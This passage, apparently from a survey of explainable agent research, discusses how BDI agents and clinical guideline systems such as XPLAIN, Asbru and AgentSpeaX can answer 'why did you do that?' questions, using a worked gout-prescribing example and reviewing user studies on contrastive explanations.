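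Poor kidney function affects colchicine in much the same way, so an XPLAIN-style gout adviser would need a principle about clearance and could not reuse the one about calcium.

XPLAIN covered major portions of the adviser, but Swartout hadn't yet rebuilt the parts that assessed whether the drug was working or modelled its excretion. He argues for the new explanations by comparing them with the old ones, and reports no test of whether they helped clinicians make better decisions.

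Swartout also describes a problem that XPLAIN didn't solve. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the adviser recommends waiting three hours and then giving 0.25 mg of digitalis. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m., although a few hours either way make little difference with this drug. A sensible doctor would give the dose earlier, but the program couldn't indicate that this was fine.

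### Intentions in clinical guidelines

The same problem arises whenever software guides a clinician through a computer-interpretable guideline, which is a clinical guideline written in a formal language that software can execute. Most such languages of the 1990s could represent the steps well enough. In *The Asgaard Project*, Shahar, Miksch and Johnson (1998) designed Asbru, a language that also lets the guideline's author record what the steps are for.

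Asbru calls these purposes intentions. They belong to the guideline's author, unlike the intentions of a BDI agent, which are the agent's own commitments. An Asbru intention is a pattern over time that the clinician should achieve, maintain or avoid. The pattern can describe the patient's state, such as blood glucose within a certain range, or the provider's actions, such as monitoring glucose once a day. An intention can apply while the plan is under way or to the plan as a whole.

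Shahar and colleagues encoded a Stanford guideline for gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. One of its intentions breaks down like this:

| Part | In Asbru | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | INTENTION:OVERALL-STATE | A pattern in the patient's state over the whole plan |
| Verb | AVOID | The clinician should prevent it |
| Pattern | STATE(blood-glucose) HIGH | High blood glucose |
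| Context | GDM-Type-II | Gestational diabetes that doesn't depend on insulin |
| Start | [24 WEEKS, 24 WEEKS] | The earliest and latest start are both week 24 |
| End | [DELIVERY, DELIVERY] | The period ends at delivery |
| Duration | [7 DAYS, _] | At least seven days, with no maximum |
| Counting from | CONCEPTION | Week 24 means 24 weeks after conception |

In other words, from week 24 until the birth, the patient's glucose shouldn't stay high for a week. An explanation program could turn this into a decent answer when someone asks why the patient has to keep measuring her glucose.

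The plan has a separate set of conditions that control when it starts, pauses and stops. One of them suspends the plan once glucose has been high for four days, which presumably leaves time to act before the week is up. Once a plan is running, the software uses these conditions, not the intentions, to decide what to do next, so deleting every intention in the file wouldn't change the next step.

An Asbru intention is therefore weaker evidence of why the program acted than a goal in XPLAIN's tree, because XPLAIN's goals helped to produce the code. The intention records what the author wanted to achieve, and the author has to make sure that the conditions serve it. Shahar and colleagues planned checks for this. Some are purely logical, such as whether a visit to the dietitian every Tuesday satisfies an intention of at least four visits a month. Others need medical knowledge, and Shahar and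 colleagues accept that these can catch only gross inconsistencies.

### When a clinician does something else

The intentions are mainly useful for critiquing, in which software compares a clinician's decisions with the guideline and comments on the differences. A program that stores only the steps has to treat every departure from them as an error.

Shahar and colleagues give the example of a patient with insulin-dependent diabetes whose glucose is high around bedtime for the second time in a week. The guideline might prescribe more insulin before dinner, but the clinician instead advises the patient to eat fewer carbohydrates at dinner. This differs from the prescribed action, but the software has a record that insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrates raise it, so eating fewer carbohydrates should have a similar effect. The guideline's intention is to avoid more than two episodes of high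 glucose a week. The advice serves that intention, so the program accepts it and can help carry it out.

Conversely, a clinician may follow every step without the patient reaching the intended state, which may indicate a complication or a guideline that isn't working. *Medical quality assessment by scoring adherence to guideline intentions* (2001) extends the approach with a formal language for scoring how well clinicians served the guideline authors' intentions.

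This would suit the GP in the gout case, who might prefer to inject the joint. If someone had recorded what a steroid injection does, the agent could recognise that an injection serves the goal of ending the flare, even if it had no plan that included one.

If ending the flare is the only intention on file and the GP prescribes naproxen, the program would accept the prescription because naproxen treats gout flares, even though it could harm the patient's kidneys. To prevent this, the author would also have to record the intention of avoiding kidney injury. A clinician who follows the prescribed steps avoids some harms that the author considered but never wrote down. Software that accepts any treatment that achieves the goal protects the patient only from the harms on its list. A later system, GoCom, arranges goals in trees for patients with several diseases, for whom that list gets long.

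Shahar and colleagues had built the software that runs Asbru plans but were still developing the critiquing methods. A decade later, in *Intention-based Expressions in GASTINE*, Latoszek-Berendsen, de Clercq and colleagues (2009) put a heart failure guideline into GASTINE, their tool for writing and running guidelines with intentions. In doing so, they found and addressed some general shortcomings in the design. They also added backtracking and plan recognition, which infers what users are trying to do from their actions.

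They report that the improved system is "rather flexible" and permits departures in the spirit of the guideline. It also uses the intentions to explain why it suggested an action. This is useful evidence that developers can encode a guideline for a common disease in this way. On whether the explanations help users, they say only that "it is assumed" that seeing the intention gives better insight into the advice.

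### What it costs to record a purpose

The most revealing attempt to use Asbru's intentions largely failed. In *Using Critiquing for Improving Medical Protocols*, Marcos, Berger and colleagues (2001) encoded the American Academy of Pediatrics' protocol for jaundice in healthy newborns. The encoding ran to 16 pages and more than 30 subplans. One treatment plan's intentions, for example, were to keep bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) below the level that calls for an exchange transfusion, and eventually to lower it to a level that needs only observation. A paediatrician then worked through seven test cases, giving a reason for each action, and the researchers compared her actions and reasons with the protocol by hand.

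Most of her actions appeared in the protocol in some form, and nearly all of them were appropriate under its conditions and timings, but her reasons mostly didn't match the encoded intentions. For example, she asked where the baby's family came from to judge the chance of G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition. The corresponding intention was to determine the possibility of haemolytic disease, the destruction of red blood cells. A doctor can see that these reasons are close, but a program treats them as different strings of text unless someone has also encoded that the deficiency can cause the disease.

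Marcos and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the protocol, which never states its intentions. They had chosen it partly for its reputation for quality, but they still had to infer the purpose of each part and decide how much detail to include, and the paediatrician chose differently. Other researchers had avoided this problem by making experts pick from a fixed list of actions and intentions, but Marcos and colleagues thought that this merely hid the differences between the protocol and actual practice. *Enabling protocol-based medical critiquing* is more hopeful and proposes to match a doctor's actions to a protocol through the intentions behind them, which Marcos and colleagues had been unable to do.

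With only one expert and seven cases, the study can't show how common such mismatches are, but it did reveal possible improvements to the protocol. For example, the paediatrician repeatedly asked for the mother's blood group, which the protocol didn't include. Without a recorded reason, this would have looked like a simple departure from the protocol. But she said she wanted to find out whether the mother's and baby's blood were incompatible, which was plainly relevant, so the researchers could ask whether the protocol should add the test or whether testing the baby was enough.

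It is hard to learn experts' reasons by asking them directly. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. He concluded that they hadn't been consciously going through the missing steps in the reasoning. An interviewer who presses for a reason may therefore get one that the expert has just worked out, which could be a good reason but isn't a record of how the expert decides.

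It is also unclear how much to record. The tetracycline rule exists because the drug discolors teeth. That can be explained by the way the drug binds in growing bone, and the binding can be explained by chemistry. Clancey proposed stopping at a reason the listener already accepts, such as not wanting black teeth. But listeners accept different reasons, so whoever encodes the guideline has to guess who the listeners will be.

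The reasons also go out of date. A good trial comparing colchicine with steroids, for example, could overturn the gout agent's preference. In a system like XPLAIN, a developer would correct the domain model and run the writer again. With a guideline annotated by hand, someone would have to find every intention and preference that the trial affected.

When a program changes, users may need an explanation of the change. A later version of the digitalis adviser replaced its fixed dose reduction for low potassium with one that depended on how low the potassium was. A doctor who had used the earlier version might wonder why a patient with slightly low potassium now got a much smaller reduction. Swartout suggested keeping the old versions and recording the reasons for each difference, so that the program could show the doctor those reasons, but he hadn't built this.

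Clancey first thought of a stored reason as objective documentation that a rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, which should explain what problems the previous version had in use and which people should expect to revise. On that view, the entry for the gout agent's preference should note that it rests on one review's table and no head-to-head trial, which would be more useful to the GP than a confident sentence about glucose.

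A language model could now draft an intention for every step of a guideline, which would remove much of the typing. The drafts would be least reliable where the guideline contains the least detail. For example, HL7's *PlanDefinition chf pathway*, an experimental machine-readable pathway for heart failure from the health data standards body, describes one action as "Daily Management strategy for Congestive Heart Failure". From that description alone, a model could produce a plausible purpose, but it would be guessing what the authors meant, as Marcos and colleagues had to. Someone who knows the medicine would still have to check each guess, ideally by asking the guideline's committee.

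## Generating an answer to "why did you do that?"

Even when all of an agent's goals are recorded, a program that explains an action still has to find the few that led to it. A clinical agent may have dozens of goals and plans, most of them unrelated to any one prescription. For a BDI agent, the search is fairly simple. The program finds the action in a diagram of the agent's goals and moves up to the top, noting the goals, the conditions checked and the options not chosen along the way.

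### The goal-plan tree

That diagram is a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal into smaller goals and finally into actions. In the definition that Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses, every node is either an action or a goal. An action has a name, a precondition that must hold before the agent can do it, and a postcondition that holds afterwards. A goal has a name, a type and at least one node below it, and each of those nodes can carry a condition on its use. The type determines what the agent does with the nodes below:

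| Type | Label | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Do all | all | Every node, in any order |
| Do in sequence | seq | Every node, in the order given |
| Choose one | one | Any one node whose condition holds |
| Choose the first available | sone | The first node, in a fixed order, whose condition holds |
| Choose the only one available | xone | The single node whose condition holds, because the conditions exclude each other |

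Here is a small tree for the gout agent. The cut-offs are simplified for illustration.

```
treat flare  [do in sequence]
 ├─ confirm flare   (precondition: joint examined)
 └─ choose a drug  [choose one]
     ├─ if eGFR is at least 30: naproxen course  [do in sequence]
     │    prescribe naproxen, then book a review
     ├─ if eGFR is at least 10: colchicine course  [do in sequence]
     │    prescribe colchicine   (precondition: not already
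     │    taking colchicine), then book a review
     └─ if no active infection: prednisolone course  [do in sequence]
          prescribe prednisolone, then book a review
```

The agent starts at the top. It confirms the flare, checks the conditions on the three courses, chooses colchicine, prescribes it and books a review. Its trace is the list of actions it performed, in order.

### Collecting the factors

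The algorithm goes back to Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, whose example is a visiting academic choosing between a free but nasty kitchen machine, a colleague's pod machine and an expensive shop. Winikoff's later version collects goals, beliefs and valuings. To answer "why did you do X?", the program does the following:

1. It lists the goals above X, but skips any node where the agent chose between options. "I wanted coffee" adds nothing to "I wanted coffee from the office".
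2. It lists the beliefs that made X possible. These are the preconditions of X and of every action before it in the trace, plus any conditions on X and on the nodes above it. It drops a precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. The academic needn't mention being at the shop when he bought coffee there, because walking to the shop was the step before.
3. At each choose-one node above X, it lists the conditions that failed and so ruled out an alternative.
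4. At the same nodes, it looks for alternatives that were available but not chosen, and records that the agent preferred its own choice to each of them.

If X isn't in the trace, the answer is simply "I didn't".

Suppose the GP asks, "Why did you prescribe colchicine?" The program finds seven factors:

| Factor | How the program finds it |
|---|---|
| Goal: treat the flare | It is at the top of the tree, above the prescription. |
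| Goal: carry out a colchicine course | It is directly above the prescription. The node between these two goals, "choose a drug", is a choice, so the program skips it. |
| Belief: the joint has been examined | This is the precondition of confirming the flare, which came earlier in the trace. |
| Belief: the patient isn't already taking colchicine | This is the precondition of the prescription itself. |
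| Belief: the eGFR is at least 10 | This is the condition on the colchicine course. |
| Belief: the eGFR is not at least 30 | This is the failed condition on the naproxen course. |
| Valuing: colchicine over prednisolone | There was no active infection, so prednisolone was available, and the agent didn't choose it. |

In English, the answer might be: "I wanted to treat the flare with a course of colchicine. Someone had examined the joint, the patient wasn't already taking colchicine, and the eGFR was at least 10. The eGFR was below 30, which ruled out naproxen, and I preferred colchicine to prednisolone."

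*Why Bad Coffee?* also includes an algorithm for writing the answer in English, but its output is rougher, with one answer ending "I desired to getShopCoffee". An older method by Harbers gives only the goal and the belief that enabled the action. For the gout patient, that would be "I wanted to treat the flare, and the eGFR was at least 10", which tells the GP nothing about the other two drugs.

The seven-factor answer is fairly close to what a human colleague would say, but it doesn't mention diabetes. The tree records that the agent prefers colchicine, but not why. *Why Bad Coffee?* deals with this by annotating each option with its effects, such as the quality, price and distance of the coffee, and ranking those effects. If the gout agent's programmers annotated each course with its effect on blood glucose, and the agent used the annotation to choose, the explanation could end with "because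 it has less effect on the patient's glucose".

The answer also doesn't explain the reduced dose. The tree contains only one colchicine course, so it doesn't represent a choice between doses. A programmer would have to add another choose-one node below the prescription, with a condition on kidney function for each dose.

If the GP asks why the agent booked the review, the program moves up through the same goals, past the same failed condition and preference, and returns the same seven factors. These explain why naproxen was unsuitable, but not why the patient needs an appointment. The review is meant to check the patient's kidneys and urate, but that purpose isn't in the tree. The algorithm's explanations are limited by the goals that someone has put above each action.

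Seven factors may also be too many for a busy GP. A narrower question, such as "why colchicine instead of naproxen?", lets a program filter them.

### What the agent has to log

The algorithm depends on which conditions held when the agent made its choice. Suppose the agent prescribes colchicine on Monday, a new blood test on Thursday puts the eGFR at 34, and the GP asks about the prescription on Friday. A program that checks the conditions against Friday's data will find that naproxen is available and report that the agent preferred colchicine to naproxen, although the agent made no such comparison on Monday.

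The agent therefore has to record its beliefs as well as its actions. By contrast, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues note in *The Secret Life of Traces*, software that checks whether a system has broken a rule can often work from a list of events alone. A program can't explain why someone went to a restaurant if the log records only the trip. The log must also record that the person was hungry or that the fridge was empty.

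Ancona and colleagues built a logger for Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents. On each pass through the agent's loop, it records the agent's beliefs and plans, what the agent has just perceived, the events waiting for attention and the choices it makes. A log for the gout patient might look like this:

| Time | Event | Beliefs and options at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:02 | GP's note arrives | Flare in big toe, joint examined, no infection on record, no colchicine on record |
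| Mon 09:03 | Laboratory result arrives | eGFR 25, sample taken on Friday |
| Mon 09:04 | Agent confirms flare | Joint examined |
| Mon 09:04 | Agent selects colchicine course | Naproxen unavailable, colchicine and prednisolone available, colchicine preferred because of glucose |
| Mon 09:05 | Agent prescribes colchicine | No colchicine on record |

The reason for the preference, in the fourth row, is probably the easiest entry to leave out. Davies and Esfandiari point out in *Ex-Plan* that without it, a program can show why an option was blocked but not why the agent preferred one available option to another. They also warn about beliefs that an agent derives by rule. If the gout agent inferred "NSAIDs are unsafe" from the eGFR, an ordinary log might record the new eGFR but not the changed conclusion that blocked naproxen.

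Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design for robots that would prevent some of these gaps. They route all the robot's information through a central unit that makes decisions and explains them. Other components may exchange data directly only if the central unit gets the same data at the same time. In a clinic, the central unit would also get the output of any neural network that reads scans, since the agent's belief that the patient has gout may have come from one.

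### How a tree can misreport what happened

Even with a complete log, the explanation can be wrong if the tree misrepresents how the agent chooses. The agent described earlier, whose programmer typed the plans in alphabetical order, takes the first one available, so its drug choice is a "choose the first available" node. For that type, the program lists only the failed conditions of options earlier in the order and records no valuings. Colchicine comes first in the alphabet, so the correct answer has five factors and mentions neither naproxen nor prednisolone. If a developer drew the node as an ordinary "choose one", the program would produce all seven factors, including a preference the agent never had.

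A tree drawn at design time can also go out of date. If a developer raises the naproxen cut-off from 30 to 60 after the prescription, a program working from the new tree will give the GP a condition that the agent never checked.

Repeated actions are harder to handle. Suppose the patient has a second flare, this time with a chest infection, and the agent prescribes colchicine again. The first time, the agent preferred colchicine to prednisolone, but the second time, the infection ruled out prednisolone. The tree has only one node for prescribing colchicine, so a program cannot use it to separate the two sets of reasons.

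### Explaining from the plans that ran

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the general tree with a record of the plans the agent actually started. Each entry, called a plan instance, is a copy of a plan that includes the patient's details and the time the agent selected it. Every factor in an explanation then has a time too, and the question must include one, as in "why did you prescribe colchicine at 09:05 on Monday?"

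The rules otherwise resemble those of the earlier algorithm. A goal counts as a factor if the agent adopted a plan for it and took the action as part of that plan. The program checks the conditions of the selected plan and its alternatives against the beliefs logged when the agent made the selection. A valuing counts as a factor only if the two plans it compares were both available at that moment and the agent applied a preference between them.

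The paper's test case is a cleaning robot that searches a grid for garbage. Asked why the robot picked up garbage at step 2, the explainer lists five goals and three beliefs. One belief is that there was no garbage, and another is that there was. These would contradict each other without times attached, but they refer to different steps. The robot found nothing at step 1, carried on searching and found garbage at step 2.

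AgentSpeaX also lets agents question each other with two messages, AskWhy and TellWhy. A pharmacy's agent could ask the gout agent about the prescription before dispensing it, and its dispensing plan would pause until the reply arrived. The reply is a structured set of factors, so the pharmacy's agent could check the eGFR against its own records.

The system is still a prototype. Its developers translated the robot's log into the explainer's format by hand, although they expect to automate this. Each action must belong to only one plan instance, so a programmer would have to give different names to the three "book a review" steps in the gout tree. The system only partly supports plans triggered by a change in the agent's beliefs, which matters for an agent that acts when a laboratory result arrives.

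The general definition in *AgentSpeaX* allows a preference to come from the order of plans in the library, so an explainer could report that the agent preferred colchicine when that plan was merely listed first. Jason always takes the first available plan, and the version for Jason is stricter, reporting a valuing only if the log contains separate information about preferences.

### What the answer guarantees

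If the log is accurate and the explainer's account of how the agent chooses is correct, every factor in the answer is a goal, condition or preference that the agent used in choosing the action. When information about a factor is missing, AgentSpeaX leaves that factor out, so the answer may be incomplete but should not include anything invented.

The guarantee doesn't mean that the agent would have acted differently if a factor had been absent. With an eGFR of 35, naproxen would have been available, but the agent might still have preferred colchicine. The seven factors aren't enough to tell which drug it would have chosen.

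Programmers name an agent's goals, and the names may not accurately describe what the agent does. Renaming "treat flare" to "protect the kidneys" would change the explanation but not the agent's behavior, so someone has to check that each name fits the plans below it.

Negative beliefs also need careful wording. Jason, like many logic-based systems, treats a statement as false if it can't prove it true. "The patient isn't already taking colchicine" may therefore mean only that the agent found no record of it. The patient could have half a packet left over from the last flare. "I found no record of colchicine" would be more accurate and would prompt the GP to ask the patient.

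A faithful answer can also rest on a false belief, such as an out-of-date eGFR, or on a bad goal, such as always prescribing the cheapest drug.

### When a plan fails

The patient from the earlier example starts vomiting two days into the colchicine course. If the agent hasn't yet booked the review, the course is still running, and the agent marks it as failed. In most BDI languages, when a step fails, the whole sequence fails, and the agent moves up the tree until it reaches a choice with another option left. Here it returns to "choose a drug" and prescribes prednisolone.

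If the GP asks why, the basic algorithm gives a bad answer. The patient's eGFR is still above 10, so the condition on colchicine holds, and the program concludes that the agent preferred prednisolone to colchicine. The agent actually preferred colchicine and tried it first. The program also reports that the patient wasn't already taking colchicine, because that was a precondition of an earlier action in the trace.

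The original algorithm in *Why Bad Coffee?* avoids both mistakes. It ignores failed branches when it collects beliefs and preferences, then adds a separate factor of the form "I tried N but it failed". The GP would learn that the eGFR ruled out naproxen, that there was no infection to rule out prednisolone, and that the agent had tried colchicine without success. Winikoff's 2026 definition has no such factor, so a clinical system based on it would need to restore it. The log would also have to show that the course failed because of vomiting, because "it failed" could also mean that the pharmacy had run out.

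Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, had already worked out how to trace such failures for programmers. The trace marks each step as a success or failure, and the method explains an agent's choice of plan by showing that every earlier plan in the list was unavailable or had already failed. The programmer can then ask about any part of the answer, including why the agent held a certain belief. The questions can continue back to the goal that someone originally gave the agent, at which point the only answer is that the agent was given that goal.

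### Questions about what the agent didn't do

Winikoff's debugging method also covers "why didn't you?" questions about both actions and beliefs. GPs are likely to ask these often, because a GP who expected naproxen will want to know why the agent didn't recommend it.

*Ex-Plan* answers with a specific event. It finds the plan behind the agent's action and the most similar plan that contains the alternative action, then lists the conditions that only the second plan requires. For each of those conditions, it searches backwards through the log for the last event that made the condition false. In one of its three test scenarios, a household robot orders beer instead of fetching one from the fridge, and Ex-Plan traces this to the moment the robot dropped its belief that the fridge contained beer. For naproxen, the equivalent event would be the laboratory result arriving at 09:03 on Monday. This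 is more useful to the GP than "the eGFR is below 30", because it identifies which result the agent used.

The same search would find nothing for prednisolone, because no event had blocked it. The program would need the logged preference to explain that choice. The library has no plan for a steroid injection, so the program would have nothing to compare.

People may also want to know in advance what an agent would refuse to do. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a nuclear inspector who asks a rover why it can't go to a certain point. The explainer gives the agent the instruction as a dry run, finds which condition stops the plan, and replies that the point is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. A hospital pharmacist could likewise ask the gout agent why it can't prescribe naproxen to a patient with an eGFR of 25. If the dry run succeeded, the pharmacist would have found a fault before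 it affected a patient. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, and the agent's reasoning loop would need changes so that a dry run never issued a real prescription.

All of these methods start from goals that the agent has adopted, so they can't explain why it lacks one. The GP might ask why the agent is treating this flare but doing nothing to lower the patient's urate and prevent the next one. In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues address this by dividing the process that turns a desire into an intention into four stages. A goal must become active, pass an evaluation, be chosen over incompatible goals and have a workable plan. At each stage, the agent saves the arguments for and against advancing the goal. If the gout agent kept such a record, it could show whether it had never considered lowering the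 urate, had postponed it until the flare was over, or had no plan for doing it.

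## Choosing which reasons to state

The GP already knows some of the seven factors behind the colchicine prescription, and may well have examined the joint. A larger tree would add more factors through its extra layers of goals and choices. The program therefore needs a rule for which factors to leave out, and one option is to base it on what the GP expected the agent to do.

### The contrastive filter

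Someone who asks "why colchicine?" often means "why colchicine instead of naproxen?" Researchers call this a contrastive question, and they call naproxen, the option the agent didn't take, the foil. Winikoff uses the foil as a filter. The program works out the factors for colchicine as before, then removes those that have no bearing on the contrast with naproxen:

- It removes any goal that sits above both actions in the tree, because either drug would have served it, along with any condition attached to such a goal.
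- It removes the preconditions of earlier steps but keeps those of the action itself.
- It finds the choice at which the two options part. It keeps the failed conditions and preferences from that choice and from any choices between it and the action, and removes those from choices higher up.

For the gout patient, seven factors become five:

| Factor | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: treat the flare | No | Naproxen would have served it too. |
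| Goal: carry out a colchicine course | Yes | It is above the colchicine prescription only. |
| Belief: the joint has been examined | No | It belongs to an earlier step. |
| Belief: the patient isn't already taking colchicine | Yes | It is a precondition of the prescription itself. |
| Belief: the eGFR is at least 10 | Yes | It is the condition on the colchicine course. |
| Belief: the eGFR is not at least 30 | Yes | It ruled out naproxen. |
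| Valuing: colchicine over prednisolone | Yes | It comes from the choice at which colchicine and naproxen part. |

The filter keeps the preference over prednisolone although nobody asked about prednisolone. It keeps everything from the choice between the drugs, so the program would give the same five factors if the GP asked "why colchicine instead of prednisolone?" A colleague would talk about the kidneys in answer to the original question and blood glucose in answer to this one. A stricter rule could keep only the failed condition or preference that concerns the alternative drug named in the question. This rule would be easy to add, but it isn't part of Winikoff's definition.

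The filter removes more factors when the options diverge lower in the tree. In the coffee example, the visiting academic can use the kitchen machine with his own staff card or a colleague's. If someone asks why he got his own card instead of his colleague's, the filter leaves only two of the six factors, that he has a card and that he prefers to use it. It removes everything about the shop and the pod machine because those factors belong to a higher choice. Similarly, if the gout tree had a choice of doses below the colchicine course, the answer to "why the reduced dose instead of the usual one?" would not mention naproxen or prednisolone.

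An agent that takes the first available plan from an alphabetical list would give only three factors: the goal of a colchicine course, the eGFR of at least 10, and the absence of colchicine on the record. This explanation is accurate because the agent stopped at colchicine and never considered naproxen, but it may sound evasive to a GP who asked about naproxen.

If the GP doesn't name a foil, the program can find all the valid ones and keep any factor that would pass the filter for at least one of them. A valid foil is an action that the agent didn't take but that could have started a different branch at some choice in the tree. Prescribing naproxen and prescribing prednisolone both qualify, and the answer is the same five factors. Booking the review has no valid foil, because it comes second in its branch. The filter would return nothing for it, so the program would have to fall back on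 the full explanation.

The rule about earlier steps comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them, so they must accept every step before it. That is reasonable between colleagues, but a GP can also accept an earlier step because nobody has noticed a mistake in it. For example, the record might wrongly show that someone examined the joint. The patient could have an infection, and the filter would have removed the one factor that might have alerted the GP.

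### How much shorter the answers get

A contrastive explanation can't be longer than the full one, so Winikoff measured how much shorter it was. He generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, modelled loosely on an existing tree for making pancakes, and compared the two explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stopped increasing. On two ready-made trees, for controlling a lift and for logistics, the contrastive explanations were also much shorter than the full ones.

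The levelling-off probably depends in part on how he built the trees. No goal had more than five branches, so no choice had more than four rejected options. At an ordinary choose-one node, each rejected option adds a factor, either a failed condition or a preference. An agent choosing among fifteen antibiotics at a single node would therefore have at least fourteen factors left after filtering. Such an agent would need the stricter rule, or a tree that groups the drugs by class.

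### Whether people do better with them

Winikoff also ran an online survey with two imaginary systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants saw three scenarios for each system and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings for contrastive explanations were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. For full explanations, the paper gives medians of 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage and the reverse in another. Either way, both are lower than the contrastive medians and the medians for people who had no explanation, which were 3.33 and 3.5. However, neither kind of explanation differed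 significantly from no explanation in its effect on trust.

At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them. Their preferences depended on the scenario:

| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were all at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
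| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | It wasn't at the charging station | Full |
| Drone handed over supplies | It was with the responder and holding the supplies, which it hadn't yet delivered | No clear preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | It wasn't at the depot or holding the supplies | No clear preference |

The spatula answer suits people who wondered why the robot didn't toss the pancake. Winikoff suggests that people may not have considered tossing it, and the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready. The charging station example seems to have the same problem. People presumably wanted to know why the drone was going to charge at all, and only the full explanation mentioned the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil. For the gout agent, a GP could tap "naproxen"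 on a list of alternatives.

Participants also judged whether the system had done the right thing. In the first two scenarios, those given contrastive explanations were more confident that it had than those given full ones. In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, those given full explanations were significantly less confident than those given none. Participants preferred the full explanations in these same two scenarios, so the explanations they preferred also reduced their confidence in a system that was behaving correctly. Winikoff speculates that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce confidence.

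The survey found no difference in how people rated the two versions' quality or level of detail. People with contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in one scenario out of six (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance. Omeiza and colleagues, whose work on self-driving cars Winikoff cites, also found that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss.

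The trust result is promising but has limitations. Winikoff excluded about a fifth of the people who had passed the attention checks because of their answers about trust, the outcome he was measuring. Two of the drone's full explanations also seem to give the wrong task (guiding a responder, when the drone was delivering supplies), which could have lowered trust in the full version. The systems did nothing wrong in any scenario, so more trust was a good result here, but the survey can't show whether people given contrastive explanations would also trust a system that had made a mistake.

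### Goals, beliefs or preferences

If there is room for only one or two factors, designers must also choose which kind to favour. Much of the early evidence comes from research around 2010 on characters in training simulations. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, reports three small studies in which people judged how useful explanations were for learning a task.

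In the first study, eight instructors from the Dutch navy played through a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained a single belief or goal and the other 26 contained two. The instructors then chose between ready-made explanations, each with one belief or one goal. In the second study, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting made similar choices about a fire in a house.

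| Type of action | Navy instructors | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| One of several steps, all needed, in any order | 83% goals, 17% beliefs | 41% goals, 50% beliefs |
| A step in a fixed sequence | 72% goals, 28% beliefs | 57% goals, 34% beliefs |
| One option chosen from several | Not tested | 16% goals, 85% beliefs |
| A step needed only in certain conditions | Not tested | 4% goals, 97% beliefs |

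(The newcomers could also choose the character's next step as the explanation, which accounts for most of the missing percentages.)

Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers can often guess the goal behind an action but not the facts behind it, and that experts may overlook this or pay more attention to the bigger picture. But the two groups judged different tasks, and only the newcomers judged choices between options, which most resemble choosing a drug. In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions. Even for choices, they found goals more useful than beliefs, rating goals 3.0 out of 5 and beliefs 2.4. When they could select any elements from the cook's goal tree, they often chose a goal and a belief together.

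In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) showed 19 children and 19 adults a small humanoid robot performing actions meant to help manage type 1 diabetes. The adults were more likely than the children to prefer explanations based on goals.

Neither of these projects tested valuings, which proved popular in the survey for *Why Bad Coffee?*. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 online participants to rank five explanations of where the academic got his coffee. The two that ranked highest were one that combined a preference with the relevant facts and one that made a specific comparison, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Simply stating that it was the best coffee available ranked last in two of the three groups. An agent that tells a GP only that colchicine is "the preferred option" would make the same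 mistake.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked 74 people about an imaginary phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Of five explanations, participants most preferred the one that contained beliefs and a valuing. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals. Participants disliked links, which explain one step as preparation for another, such as buying a ticket in order to catch the bus. But the only explanation with a link was also the longest, so its length may be why they disliked it.

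The scenario probably explains much of the figure of 11. The missing bicycle ruled out cycling but not walking, and only the valuing (the bus is faster) explained why the assistant hadn't left the user to walk. Explanations without the valuing therefore gave only half of the answer. Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that limiting explanations to one element, as earlier researchers had done, makes them too short.

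A much larger study had a similar result. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck had 468 people rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation gave a goal, a belief, or both, or just repeated the action. People found a goal and a belief together most useful overall, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistered plan. The study didn't test valuings.

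These findings are easier to reconcile if the best reason to state depends on what the listener is missing. The listener needs to hear the agent's belief when something has ruled out the foil, as the eGFR ruled out naproxen. If the foil was available, as prednisolone was, the listener needs to hear the preference and ideally the reason for it. A goal helps most when the listener can't see what the action is for, as with the agent's search for clarithromycin. However, the pancake ratings don't fit this account, and no study has tested it directly.

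### When to explain at all

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied when people want an explanation and what it should contain. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. For example, someone asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it first goes to the dishwasher without the cups because it can't open the door with its hands full.

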